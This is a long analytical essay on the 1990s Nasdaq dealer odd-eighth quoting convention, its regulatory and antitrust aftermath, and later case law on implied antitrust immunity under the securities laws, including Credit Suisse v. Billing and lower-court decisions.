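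Preference trading probably weakened competition, but the quoting pattern was less stable than Godek's account suggests. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) identified 67 stocks in which dealers started using odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. Dealers often made the change within a day, and spreads changed dramatically with it.

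Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, looked at stocks that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. Spreads fell sharply and immediately in stocks whose dealers had avoided odd-eighth quotes, but not in those quoted in both odd and even eighths. If the stocks in the first group had themselves been unusually costly to trade, their spreads should have stayed wide after the move. Barclay disclosed that he was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, so his findings warrant some caution.

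*Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) combines the two kinds of explanation in one model. In a dealer market with a minimum price step, competition need not push spreads down to dealers' costs, and avoiding odd eighths can help dealers coordinate on wider ones. On this view, the market's structure made coordination possible and profitable but did not excuse it.

### How dealers kept each other in line

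Price data alone could not establish whether the dealers had an agreement. The Justice Department took more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded telephone calls. The statement it published with its settlement, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al.* (1996), describes a convention that traders had followed for at least three decades. A dealer whose own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart was supposed to quote only in even eighths. To use odd eighths, it first had to narrow that gap.

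This discouraged small price cuts. A dealer quoting $19½ and $20¼ might want to sell at $20⅛. Under the convention it could not lower both prices by an eighth, because they would still be 75 cents apart. It could quote $19⅝ and $20⅛, but the higher bid made it more likely to buy shares it did not want.

Senior traders taught the convention to junior ones as professional ethics. Dealers who broke it got angry telephone calls, which an NASD employee once described as "price fixing calls". Some dealers also refused to trade with offenders, which was a serious threat because market makers depend on one another to fill large orders and sell unwanted shares.

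The same firms used odd eighths freely on Instinet, a private trading system closed to ordinary investors. In the ten most heavily traded stocks that had almost no odd eighths on Nasdaq, 40 to 50 percent of the firms' Instinet prices in May 1994 were odd eighths. This is strong evidence against the idea that traders simply found quarters more convenient. It is weaker evidence of collusion. Instinet was anonymous, and a better price there did not oblige dealers to give the public the same price, so a dealer acting alone also had reason to keep its better prices off the public screen. The calls and refusals to trade are harder to explain without a common understanding.

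The Justice Department found no sign that the dealers had ever met in a "smoke-filled room" to adopt the convention, and no witness could say how it began. The department argued that the practice had nevertheless become an agreement under the Sherman Act because the dealers had knowingly committed themselves to a common scheme.

### What the NASD knew

The SEC published its own findings in August 1996. It found that the NASD's Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, had discussed the convention and the telephone calls in June 1990. Committee members worried about losing business because the New York Stock Exchange had been using Nasdaq's wide spreads to win over Nasdaq-listed companies. They decided that the "ethic" was a matter for a traders' trade association.

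In June 1992, an NASD executive told senior management in a memo about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The average spread had risen from about 23 cents to 37 cents in a little over three years. The NASD did not investigate. When the 1994 study appeared, the NASD denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication of his results for $1,000.

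The SEC also found that market makers had too much influence over discipline. Committees drawn from member firms decided whether the staff could bring a case, and then judged it. Between 1991 and 1994, the NASD brought only six formal cases for failing to honor quoted prices against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest brokers. Meanwhile, it devoted substantial resources to policing firms that traded heavily through its Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small orders at dealers' quoted prices. Market makers disliked these firms. The NASD's New York committee delayed some of their membership applications and pressed for restrictions that NASD rules did not allow.

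Since 1975 the SEC had been able to overturn unfair refusals of membership, but it did not detect the pattern until it opened a formal inquiry in the fall of 1994. That was after the study, the first private suits and the start of the Justice Department's investigation. The SEC had also temporarily approved NASD rules that limited access to the small-order system. It acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

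The case is good evidence that supervision can fail even when the supervising agency has ample power. It does not show that antitrust enforcement is a reliable substitute, because according to the traders, the convention had survived for decades without a successful antitrust challenge. Neither the agency nor antitrust enforcers responded effectively until outsiders analyzed the prices and published their findings.

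### The settlements and the new NASD

On July 17, 1996, the Justice Department sued 24 firms for price fixing and settled with them the same day. The firms admitted nothing and paid no damages under the settlement. They agreed not to coordinate quotes, and not to harass or refuse to trade with dealers who narrowed spreads. Each firm also had to record and review 3.5 percent of its traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week, and the Department could visit unannounced to listen in. The Department knew of no earlier order in a government antitrust case with such a requirement.

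In 1998, Judge Robert Sweet of the federal court in New York approved settlements of about $1 billion in the private suits. These settlements gave the plaintiffs compensation that neither government settlement provided.

Spreads had already narrowed before either government settlement. Among 224 of the most heavily traded stocks, the average inside spread fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996. Publicity, private suits and the investigations overlapped in this period, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

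In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more enforcement staff. The industry committees lost their power to block charges. Professional hearing officers would now preside over disciplinary cases, though industry members still made up the majority of each panel.

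Part of the reorganization had already begun. In September 1995, a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended that the NASD separate its regulatory work from the running of Nasdaq and give the public at least half the seats on its boards. In April 1996, the SEC temporarily approved moving these functions to two subsidiaries, NASD Regulation and the Nasdaq Stock Market. People from outside the industry became a majority on the NASD's own board, a change that Thomas cites as a lesson for AI regulation.

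The SEC also changed the market's rules. Starting in January 1997, it phased in reforms that required Nasdaq's public display of the best prices to include those that market makers posted on electronic networks such as Instinet (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Dealers could no longer offer one another better prices on these networks while leaving the public quotes unchanged. An antitrust court can forbid an agreement but is poorly placed to redesign a trading system in this way.

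### Could investors bring the same suit today?

Implied immunity does not appear to have affected the outcome. The 33 defendants in *In re NASDAQ Market-Makers Antitrust Litigation* argued that the complaint was not specific enough, and the judge agreed but let the investors amend it (Sweet, 1995). The parties later settled without a ruling on whether the Exchange Act displaced antitrust law.

The defendants could have made a case for immunity even then by relying on the broad reading of *NASD*, under which the SEC's general control over the association protected even informal conduct by its members. The narrower reading gave the convention little protection, because no statute authorized the convention and the SEC had never approved it.

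Since *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), courts have applied four factors to decide whether securities law and an antitrust suit are clearly incompatible. Defendants seeking immunity in a suit like the Nasdaq one would start with the SEC's authority over quotations. Nasdaq's rules already set minimum price steps, and a rule requiring 25-cent steps would have had much the same effect as the convention. The SEC was also using its authority by 1996, though it had begun late.

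In 2002 a judge asked the SEC for its views on suits over initial public offerings, and the SEC responded with a broader argument for immunity. In its brief in *In re Initial Public Offering Antitrust Litigation*, it wrote that Congress had told it to weigh competition against other goals, and that antitrust plaintiffs should not build conspiracies out of conduct the SEC permits. Nasdaq dealers had to discuss prices to trade with each other, and could lawfully match a competitor's quote. A jury might mistake some of this for collusion, and dealers afraid of treble damages might avoid useful conversations.

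The Justice Department took a different view in litigation over options exchanges, which allegedly agreed not to list the same options. In its *Memorandum of United States of America as Amicus Curiae*, the department argued that antitrust law still applies to agreements the SEC prohibits. The Nasdaq settlements partly support this position. The Justice Department's order expressly allowed anything that securities law authorized or required, including under SEC and NASD rules, and the SEC's order three weeks later had the same aims. But two agencies can coordinate their settlements more easily than many private plaintiffs and juries can follow one policy.

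The options case went against the Department. In 2003, Judge Kearse of the Second Circuit held that securities law had displaced the antitrust claims, even though the SEC by then prohibited the alleged agreements. The SEC had the power to permit them, and its policy had changed over the years. A court could apply the same reasoning to the size of price steps on Nasdaq.

Investors would therefore have a better chance if they based their suit on the threats and the refusals to trade rather than on the quotes alone. The SEC might one day approve wider price steps, but it seems unlikely to let dealers punish a competitor for offering the public a better price.

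## Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007): the four-factor test

The Supreme Court did not decide another case on implied immunity under the securities laws until *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), more than thirty years after *Gordon* and *NASD*. Investors sued investment banks over how the banks had sold shares in technology companies during the boom of the late 1990s, and argued that the SEC itself prohibited what the banks had done. The Court accepted this for the sake of argument and still held the banks immune, using four factors drawn from the 1975 cases.

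### How underwriters sell new shares

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), usually hires a group of investment banks to underwrite the sale. The group, called a syndicate, promises to buy all the new shares on a set date at a discount from the offering price. It then resells them to investors at the full price and keeps the difference as its commission.

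The syndicate's main task is to work out how many shares the company can sell and at what price. It files a preliminary estimate with the SEC and then holds a "road show", at which the banks and the company's representatives meet potential investors. In a process called bookbuilding, the banks ask how many shares each investor might buy at various prices and how long the investor expects to hold them. Afterward the syndicate and the company agree on the final price.

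In an IPO, banks that otherwise compete agree on a price and on whom to sell to. Cooperating spreads the risk that nobody will want the shares and lets the banks reach more investors than one could alone. The SEC considers road shows and bookbuilding essential to a successful IPO.

### Laddering, tying and inflated commissions

In January 2002, 60 investors filed two class actions against 10 leading investment banks. The suits covered the IPOs of several hundred technology-related companies between March 1997 and December 2000. Demand for many of these shares was high, and the plaintiffs alleged that the banks had agreed among themselves to exploit that demand by attaching conditions to each allocation.

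One alleged condition was laddering, in which an investor promises to buy more of the stock at rising prices once public trading begins. Suppose a bank allocates 10,000 shares at $20 to an investor who promises to buy another 5,000 at $30 and 5,000 more at $40. Those later orders help push up the market price, so other investors pay more for their shares.

The banks also allegedly engaged in tying, requiring investors to buy other, less attractive securities to get the popular ones. Finally, investors allegedly had to pay inflated commissions, either on later trades or indirectly by buying shares in a company's follow-up offering, which earned the banks a second underwriting discount.

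The plaintiffs in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the commercial bribery provision of the Robinson-Patman Act and state antitrust laws. According to Rebarber (2011), they claimed to represent both the investors who had received IPO shares and those who had bought afterward at inflated prices.

### Opposite rulings below

Judge William Pauley of the federal court in New York dismissed the suits in 2003. The SEC had told him it wanted complete immunity for the banks, while the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had told him it wanted none. As Rebarber recounts, Pauley examined the SEC's extensive power over brokers and dealers and found a "plain repugnancy" between antitrust law and the regulatory scheme. He also held that federal law displaced the state claims.

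The Second Circuit reinstated the suits in 2005. Judge Richard Wesley found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that Congress wanted to immunize such tying arrangements. He saw no danger that the banks would face irreconcilable commands, since the SEC had never authorized the conduct. The same court had found immunity in the options case two years earlier, but in that case the SEC's policy had changed over time.

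The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit on June 18, 2007. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for six justices. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the banks should win but rejected the majority's reasons, Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and Justice Anthony Kennedy took no part.

### The four factors

Breyer described the question as whether securities law and the antitrust complaint are "clearly incompatible", given the context and likely consequences. He found four considerations in *Gordon* and *NASD*:

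1. Securities law gives a regulator authority to supervise the conduct.
2. The regulator uses that authority.
3. Applying both bodies of law would create a risk of conflicting guidance, requirements, duties, privileges or standards of conduct.
4. The conduct lies squarely within the area of market activity that securities law seeks to regulate.

The U.S. Supreme Court called the first three factors "critical" and only noted the fourth, though it listed the fourth first in its summary. It did not say how much weight each factor carries, or whether a defendant who fails on one can still win. This made no difference in *Billing*, because Breyer thought the parties could reasonably dispute only the third.

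The SEC's authority was clear. Congress had given it power over bookbuilding and over what underwriters tell customers during road shows, and a general power to define and prevent manipulative practices. Breyer wrote that the SEC could forbid, permit, encourage or limit virtually everything underwriters do. None of the provisions he cited mentions laddering or tying, whereas the statute in *Gordon* specifically mentioned commission rates.

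The SEC had also used its authority. It had issued rules and detailed guidance on what underwriters could do and say, and had brought cases against banks that broke the rules. Breyer added that private investors had sued under securities law over virtually identical conduct. He asked whether the SEC regulated conduct "of the general kind now at issue", so the banks did not have to show that it had examined the particular deals in the complaint.

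On the fourth factor, Breyer placed the joint marketing of new shares "at the very heart of the securities marketing enterprise". IPOs raise money for new companies and spread ownership among the public.

### How could there be a conflict?

On the third factor, the plaintiffs argued that securities law and antitrust law both prohibited the alleged conduct, so a bank could obey both by not doing it.

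Breyer first read the suits narrowly, as an attack on the methods by which the banks allegedly collected excessive commissions. He did not read them as an attack on syndicates, on ordinary joint marketing, or on the level of the commissions the banks had agreed on, since *Gordon* protected agreements on commission levels. He accepted for the sake of argument that the SEC disapproved of the banks' alleged methods and would continue to do so.

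He still found a conflict because he expected antitrust courts to misjudge which conduct the SEC had prohibited. Banks, fearing treble damages, would then avoid lawful conduct as well.

The SEC's fine distinctions were the first source of mistakes. Before the distribution of an IPO was complete, an underwriter could not ask customers whether they planned to place orders as soon as trading began, or at what price and in what quantity. But the SEC encouraged it to ask what position a customer wanted in the longer term, for example three to six months, and at what prices the customer might build it. An investor who mentions a plan to buy more shares may be answering either question.

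The rules on tying and commissions were no easier to apply. The SEC tried to stop underwriters from demanding any payment beyond the price of the shares. But it would let them favor a customer who had hired them for other services, if the customer had not paid excessively for those services. The NASD had proposed a similar rule. A jury would have to decide when a brokerage commission becomes excessive, and Breyer doubted that anyone but the SEC could do so with confidence. He also thought only a securities expert could say whether the SEC's current rules were likely to be permanent.

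Much of this guidance dated from 2004 and 2005, years after the IPOs, and some of it was only proposed. This supports Breyer's claim that the line was hard to see, since banks in 1999 had less guidance than the Court did. But it supports less strongly his picture of a regulator that had carefully separated good practices from bad ones.

Breyer was also concerned that the same evidence could point to lawful or unlawful conduct. For example, a banker might ask an investor how long she will hold her shares, and she might describe her short-term and long-term plans. A plaintiff could present the conversation as evidence of laddering. The bank could reply that it was looking for investors who would not sell immediately, which is a legitimate aim of bookbuilding.

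Finally, plaintiffs could sue in dozens of courts across the country, and Breyer thought that judges and juries without expertise in securities would reach different conclusions from similar facts. A bank that won in one city could not then assume that the same conduct was safe in another.

The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that other antitrust suits raise this problem to some degree. It thought the problem was worse in *Billing* because mistakes were unusually likely and would be unusually harmful. Underwriters have to talk to investors and to each other to sell an IPO, and the economy depends on IPOs to finance new companies. The SEC had warned in the trial court that antitrust suits would have a "chilling effect" on valuable joint activity.

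Each step of this argument is plausible, but Breyer gave no example of an antitrust court that had punished underwriters for something the SEC allowed. He relied on the SEC's prediction, the wording of its rules and an article by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who expected jury trials in regulated industries to produce inconsistent results.

### The need for antitrust suits

Breyer also concluded that the public would lose little without antitrust suits. The SEC was enforcing its rules, and investors could seek damages under securities law. The SEC also had to consider competition whenever it made a rule, which made antitrust suits somewhat less necessary.

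He also worried that plaintiffs were using antitrust law to avoid the limits on securities suits. Congress had tightened the procedural requirements for such suits in 1995 and 1998 to weed out weak ones. Investors could escape these requirements if they were able to "dress what is essentially a securities complaint in antitrust clothing".

Securities suits are a weaker substitute for antitrust suits than Breyer suggests. Kling (2011) defends the decision at length in *Securities Regulation in the Shadow of the Antitrust Laws* but concedes that the main private claim under the Exchange Act requires a misleading statement or an omission. Banks that openly agreed to impose harsh terms might harm competition without deceiving anyone. The victims would then depend on the SEC, which can choose not to act.

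### The Solicitor General's compromise

The Solicitor General, Paul Clement, supported the banks but proposed a compromise between the positions of the SEC and the Antitrust Division. He asked the Court to send the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the alleged prohibited conduct could, in practice, be separated from conduct the SEC permitted. Immunity would apply only if the two were "inextricably intertwined". Clement worried that a broader ruling might protect banks that openly divided up the underwriting market.

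The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this proposal in a paragraph. It reasoned that a trial judge who tried to separate the allegations would need the same expertise and face the same ambiguous evidence as an antitrust jury, and that different judges might again disagree. Breyer responded to Clement's example of market division by writing that it appeared to fall well outside the core of underwriting, but he expressed no view on whether it would be immune.

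A court that followed Clement's approach could also have made mistakes, but it would have had to look for evidence of conduct that was clearly forbidden. It would have needed little expertise to interpret an email telling an investor that he would get no shares unless he bought at $40 the next morning, yet under the majority's approach even an investor with that email has no antitrust claim.

### Stevens on the merits

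Stevens would have dismissed the suits because he saw no antitrust violation, which made immunity unnecessary. He regarded underwriting syndicates as joint ventures that generally help competition. After an IPO, the shares compete with a vast number of other securities, so he thought it frivolous to suggest that a syndicate could restrain trade in that market. He quoted a 1953 antitrust decision in which a trial judge found that syndicates had no effect on general market prices.

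In his view, if the banks had taken advantage of anyone, it was the companies that hired them. Some of the money that investors paid in extra commissions might otherwise have gone to those companies. That could breach the banks' duties to their clients, but it was not the kind of injury for which antitrust law compensates investors.

Stevens's argument depends on an IPO share being interchangeable with any other share. Investors' willingness to accept the alleged conditions suggests that IPO shares were not interchangeable with others, at least at the offering price. Kling makes a similar argument based on Hovenkamp's work, but notes that it fails if IPO shares form a separate market, and that underwriters may have market power over the companies they serve.

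Stevens also objected that the majority had let the burden of litigation and the risk of judicial mistakes influence its answer to a legal question. His approach would have settled this case just as quickly, but antitrust law would still have applied to underwriters who did restrain trade.

### Thomas and the savings clauses

Thomas disagreed with the premise that the securities statutes are silent about antitrust law. The Exchange Act and the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the initial sale of securities, have identically worded savings clauses, provisions that keep other legal rights in force. Under these clauses, each statute's remedies add to "any and all other rights and remedies" that the law offers.

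Thomas thought that "any and all" remedies must include antitrust remedies, because the Sherman Act was already more than forty years old when Congress wrote these clauses. He did not see why Congress had to list every kind of lawsuit, even though some other savings clauses mention antitrust specifically. He also rejected the idea that the clauses protect only state-law remedies, because other provisions in the same statutes refer to the states expressly.

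Breyer replied that the government had made the same argument in *Gordon*, and that the Court must have rejected the argument when it found immunity. He added that the plaintiffs had not raised it in the lower courts. Thomas answered that no opinion in *Silver*, *Gordon* or *NASD* had discussed the clauses, and that "omitted reasoning has little claim to precedential value".

Thomas has the stronger textual argument, and the majority barely engages with it. But if the clauses preserve every antitrust suit, as he reads them, they preserve suits over conduct the SEC has expressly approved, and *Gordon* was wrong. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to expose brokers to treble damages for fixed rates that it let the SEC supervise. One could avoid this result by reading the clauses to preserve only suits over conduct the SEC has not approved, but Thomas did not propose that.

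### Verizon v. Trinko: regulation without immunity

Three years earlier, in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court had considered a savings clause that specifically mentioned antitrust law. The case arose from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required established local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors. In late 1999, Verizon's competitors in New York complained that it was leaving many of their orders unfilled. After federal and state regulators investigated, Verizon paid $3 million to the U.S. Treasury and owed its competitors $10 million.

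The day after Verizon settled with the federal regulator, a New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T filed an antitrust class action. The firm alleged that Verizon had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization, by discriminating against rivals to discourage customers from switching to them.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the 1996 Act was in some respects "a good candidate for implication of antitrust immunity" because it created a detailed scheme that antitrust judgments could disrupt. But he held that the Act ruled out implied immunity by providing that nothing in it would "modify, impair, or supersede" the antitrust laws.

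Verizon still won. Scalia reasoned that the clause preserved existing antitrust law but did not expand it. Antitrust law rarely requires a company to help its competitors, so Verizon's breach of its duties under the 1996 Act was not automatically a Sherman Act violation. The Supreme Court also declined to create a new antitrust duty to share, partly because regulators were already dealing with the problem. It said that an antitrust suit is likely to add little where a regulatory scheme is designed to prevent and remedy harm to competition. It weighed that small benefit against the risk that courts would misjudge numerous, highly technical disputes and discourage legitimate competition.

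*Trinko* and *Billing* share much of their reasoning but apply it at different stages. In *Billing*, the Court relied on the adequacy of regulation and the fear of judicial error to find immunity, while in *Trinko* it treated them as reasons not to extend liability, so an established claim such as price fixing would have survived. An antitrust savings clause therefore protects plaintiffs, but less than its wording suggests when their theory is new.

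The Federal Trade Commission's *Is There Life After Trinko and Credit Suisse?* (2010), a statement to a House subcommittee, accepted that *Trinko* could strike a sensible balance if courts read it narrowly. The telephone rules in that case were stricter than antitrust law, covered exactly the conduct at issue, and were actively enforced. Scalia contrasted them with a scheme in which "nothing" performs the function of antitrust law, but most regulation falls between the two. The FTC thought that if *Trinko* had been decided forty years earlier, it could have endangered the government suit that broke up AT&T.

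### Immunity without approval

Academic critics of *Billing* have focused on the SEC's disapproval of the conduct. Stacey Chubbuck, Jacob Kahn and Justin Lacour, among others, argued that regulation should displace antitrust law only when the agency has permitted what the defendants did. The Federal Trade Commission similarly argued that courts in earlier cases had looked for a possible conflict between an antitrust claim and the regulator's powers, while the Court in *Billing* found a conflict that could arise only if a judge made a mistake.

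Kling responds that approval was never required. The SEC had turned against fixed commissions by the time of *Gordon*, and before *NASD* it had asked for an end to some of the restrictions on mutual fund shares. He also cites *Pan American World Airways v. United States* (1963), in which the Court ordered the dismissal of an antitrust suit over airlines' division of routes, although the aviation regulator disapproved of the conduct and had asked the Justice Department to sue.

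These cases show that an agency's current disapproval does not rule out immunity, but they do not quite cover *Billing*. The SEC had allowed fixed commissions for decades and could have allowed them again, so an antitrust court would have been second-guessing a policy choice. In *Billing*, Breyer assumed that the SEC would never permit the alleged conduct, which left only the risk that a court would confuse lawful and unlawful behavior. Kling fairly calls this a new justification for an existing doctrine, but it covers more conduct than the old one because courts can make that error in almost any closely regulated business.

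### Deterrence and capture

Critics also feared that banks would have less reason to obey the law. The SEC cannot award treble damages, and it may lack the staff to find every violation. Lemley (2010), in *Is There Life After Trinko and Credit Suisse?*, told the House subcommittee that agencies set up to restrain an industry often end up protecting it, a problem known as regulatory capture. He also described "regulatory gaming", in which companies shut out rivals by using rules that are neutral or meant to help competition. For example, a drug company may repeatedly change a medicine's formulation to stop pharmacists from substituting a generic version. He considered antitrust law a necessary check on such conduct.

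Kling answers each objection. On capture, he points out that the SEC must explain how its rules affect competition, and that courts can strike down rules that burden competition unnecessarily. He also thinks exclusive authority makes the SEC easier to hold to account, because it cannot share the blame for lax enforcement with the courts. He argues that treble damages exist to make up for undiscovered violations, and that an activity the SEC is studying is probably visible enough not to need them.

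The Nasdaq case is a problem for both answers. The SEC failed there mainly by not acting, and Kling acknowledges that courts may not review an agency's inaction very rigorously. The SEC was also supervising the market closely, yet for years it did not detect the pricing convention that dealers followed. Kling might say that the practice would not be immune because the SEC was not overseeing it, but the test in *Billing* is whether the agency regulates conduct of the same general kind, and a secret agreement about a well-regulated activity could meet it.

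Kling's argument about juries is more original. Damages cannot fall below zero, but they can exceed the real harm by any amount. Suppose the real harm is $10 million and juries err by $30 million in either direction equally often. Half of them award nothing and half award $40 million, so the average award is $20 million, twice the real harm, before the court triples it. This effect is largest when the real harm is small, which he believes is usual in competitive securities markets. The argument is sound if that belief is correct, but it supports lower damages at least as well as it supports immunity.

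### What the rule does to the regulator

Kling is mainly concerned with how the threat of antitrust suits would affect the SEC's rules. When a practice has both useful and harmful forms, the SEC can ban it, allow it, or write a rule that separates the two. If immunity required the SEC's approval, courts might misapply that rule and punish the useful forms. The SEC might then allow the whole practice to keep the courts out. Kling would therefore grant immunity whenever the SEC has authority over an activity and is actively reviewing it, even before it has made a rule.

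The SEC did write careful rules about IPO allocations. But it issued its guidance on laddering in April 2005, after Judge Pauley had dismissed the antitrust suits, so it may have been counting on the immunity it had asked for. The episode therefore neither confirms nor refutes Kling's prediction.

In *The case for rebalancing antitrust and regulation*, Shelanski worried about the opposite effect. He argued that if regulation shuts out antitrust law, regulators may have to choose between rules that are too strong and rules that are too weak as conditions change. An agency that can rely on antitrust law in the background can regulate lightly. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the agency fears mistaken verdicts more than it values the support of antitrust law.

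### Proposals to narrow the decision

The case for a narrower rule is strongest for government suits. The Federal Trade Commission observed that the Court worried mainly about a flood of private suits for treble damages, which government enforcers don't collect. They can also investigate before they sue and coordinate with the regulator. But *Billing* makes no exception for them, and in *NASD* the Court had found immunity in a suit by the Justice Department. The FTC asked Congress to clarify that public agencies may sue when anticompetitive conduct would otherwise escape effective regulation.

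Lemley wanted Congress to go further and provide that no statute or regulation limits the antitrust laws unless it expressly says so. Besides reversing *Billing*, this would abolish implied immunity and expose companies to antitrust suits even over conduct their regulator had approved, unless Congress expressly exempted it. *Trinko and Credit Suisse Revisited* (Jablon, Patel and Nurani, 2012) took a middle position and recommended that courts and agencies share or coordinate responsibility for competition in regulated industries.

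Rebarber saw less need for a correction. She considered the decision a narrow extension of earlier cases and predicted that courts would not apply it to other regulated industries or more widely within securities. Weinstein (2019) reviewed a decade of lower-court cases in *Financial Regulation in the (Receding) Shadow of Antitrust* and found her prediction about other industries more accurate than her prediction about securities.

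### How far Billing departs from Silver

Breyer quoted *Silver*'s standard, which allows an implied repeal only where necessary and only to the "minimum extent necessary", and did not overrule it. Kling thinks critics give the standard too much weight, since courts cannot use it to determine which facts matter. He also notes that *Silver* involved a gap in the SEC's powers that did not exist in *Billing*. The two decisions are consistent on that point, since the Court in *Silver* had left undecided the case of an agency with power of review.

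But the "minimum extent" standard does limit how far immunity should extend, and *Billing* departs from it. The Exchange Act can work without protecting conduct that the SEC forbids. Breyer protected that conduct in order to protect the lawful conduct close to it. Some extra immunity may be necessary for that purpose, but a court applying the standard strictly would have asked whether less would be enough. It could have let plaintiffs proceed only with evidence that clearly showed a violation of SEC rules, or paused the suit until the SEC had given its view, as the Court did with the commodities regulator in *Ricci*. The majority considered only Clement's proposal for narrower immunity and did not adopt it.

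*Silver* and *Billing* also treat the risk of error differently. In *Silver*, the Court trusted the rule of reason to protect exchanges that had to guess what antitrust courts would tolerate, but in *Billing* it treated a similar uncertainty as the main reason for immunity. *Gordon* and *NASD* had already departed somewhat from *Silver*, but in both cases the Court was protecting an agency's power to permit the conduct. *Billing* still required immunity to be necessary, as *Silver* had, but mostly dropped the requirement that it be minimal.

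## Lower-court cases since Billing: where implied immunity stops

All four factors in *Billing* depend on how a court describes the conduct. The same conduct could be described as selling new shares, which the SEC regulates closely, or as agreeing with competitors to demand kickbacks, which the SEC has never approved. Breyer did not say how broad the description should be, and lower courts have disagreed. They have also had to decide whether the factors apply when the regulator is not the SEC.

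### An agency that kept changing its mind

An equity option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price. In early 1999, investors accused five exchanges and their market makers of agreeing to list certain options on only one exchange at a time, so the exchanges did not have to compete for trading in those options. The Second Circuit found immunity in 2003, four years before *Billing*, and has relied on its own ruling since.

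*In re Stock Exchanges Options Trading Antitrust Litigation* (OpenJurist) recounts the SEC's repeated changes of course on whether exchanges could list the same options. In 1976 the SEC let exchanges list options that already traded elsewhere. In 1980 it approved a joint plan under which the exchanges took turns receiving exclusive listings of new options. In 1989 it adopted a rule against agreements to avoid listing the same options. Shortly before the rule took effect, the SEC's chairman asked the exchanges to hold off, and he repeated the request over the next two and a half years. Not all equity options could trade on several exchanges until the end of 1994. In 2000 the SEC censured some of the exchanges for resisting multiple listings and found that some had threatened or harassed member firms that proposed them.

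The investors were suing over options bought after 1994, when the SEC prohibited the alleged agreements. The SEC joined the Justice Department in telling the trial judge that antitrust law should apply. Judge Kearse gave more weight to the SEC's power to permit such agreements than to its policy at the time. She also declined to defer to the two agencies, because courts decide whether one statute displaces another.

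Her rule protects the SEC's freedom to change its mind again, but this suit may not have threatened that freedom. Damages for agreements made while the SEC prohibited them would not have stopped it from allowing such agreements later. The Justice Department had also suggested wording any injunction so that it would give way to a new SEC policy. Breyer later made the better argument for immunity, that exchanges which must cooperate on some matters may become too cautious if juries can punish them for cooperating on others. The SEC had recently authorized the options exchanges to plan jointly for linking their markets and for decimal prices.

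Before the trial judge ruled, several defendants had agreed to settle for a total of more than $84 million. The judge then refused to consider the settlements, reasoning that immunity had left him without jurisdiction. The Second Circuit held that he still had jurisdiction and sent the settlements back to him, so some investors might still receive money.

Kearse's rule leaves room for immunity when an agency has banned the conduct, but it may not when Congress has. In *Strobl v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1985), the Second Circuit refused immunity for manipulating commodity prices because the Commodity Exchange Act itself forbids manipulation and no agency could permit it. A New York State Bar Association discussion of *Strobl* raises the question of whether *Billing* has changed this. It might have, since a jury could mistake lawful trading for manipulation just as it could mistake bookbuilding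 for laddering. But in a 2009 case about natural gas prices, a federal judge in Nevada followed reasoning similar to that in *Strobl*. According to Weinstein, the judge found that both bodies of law prohibited the conduct and that recognizing it took no special expertise.

### The price of borrowed shares

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy replacements for less. If she borrows 1,000 shares, sells them at $50 and buys them back at $40, she makes $10,000, minus the broker's fee for the loan. Prime brokers, the large brokers that arrange these loans, charge more for shares that are hard to find.

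In the Second Circuit's *In re Short Sale Antitrust Litig* (2009), also known as *Electronic Trading Group v. Banc of America*, a short seller alleged that the prime brokers had agreed on which shares to call hard to borrow, whether or not they were, and on minimum fees for borrowing them. Such an agreement would be price fixing, but Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs found that every factor favored immunity.

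He acknowledged that the result depended largely on how the court framed each factor. If the court asked whether the SEC actively regulated the price of borrowed shares, the short seller would win the point. If it asked whether short selling was central to securities regulation, the brokers would. Jacobs went back to *Billing* to see how broadly the Supreme Court had framed each factor, and arrived at a different breadth for each:

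- For the area of market activity, he considered short selling as a whole.
- For the SEC's authority, he considered the brokers' role in short selling and the fees they charged.
- For the SEC's use of that authority, he considered only the brokers' role.
- For the conflict, he considered the alleged agreement on fees.

The third choice mattered most. Regulation SHO, which the SEC adopted in 2004, requires a broker to borrow the shares, arrange to borrow them, or have reasonable grounds to think it can, before accepting a short sale order. The SEC also held a public discussion of securities lending on the two days around the oral argument. Neither focused on regulating fees, but Jacobs thought it was enough that the SEC supervised what prime brokers did in short sales.

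He found two conflicts. Brokers have to ask each other which shares are available and at what price, partly to comply with Regulation SHO, and a jury might take those conversations as evidence of a conspiracy. The SEC might also someday regulate borrowing fees itself.

The possibility of future regulation is a weak reason for immunity, because an agency with broad powers might regulate almost anything in its field. The concern about conversations is more substantial, but, as the short seller argued, an agreement on minimum fees seems easier to distinguish from a question about supply than laddering was from bookbuilding. The SEC had also written detailed rules about the conduct alleged in *Billing*, whereas *Electronic Trading Group* extends immunity to a price that the agency had the power to regulate but had not regulated.

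Jacobs said that other cases might call for different levels of generality. Because all the factors pointed the same way, he did not say what a court should do when they diverge. In a brief order, *Electronic Trading Group, LLC v. Banc of America Securities LLC* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

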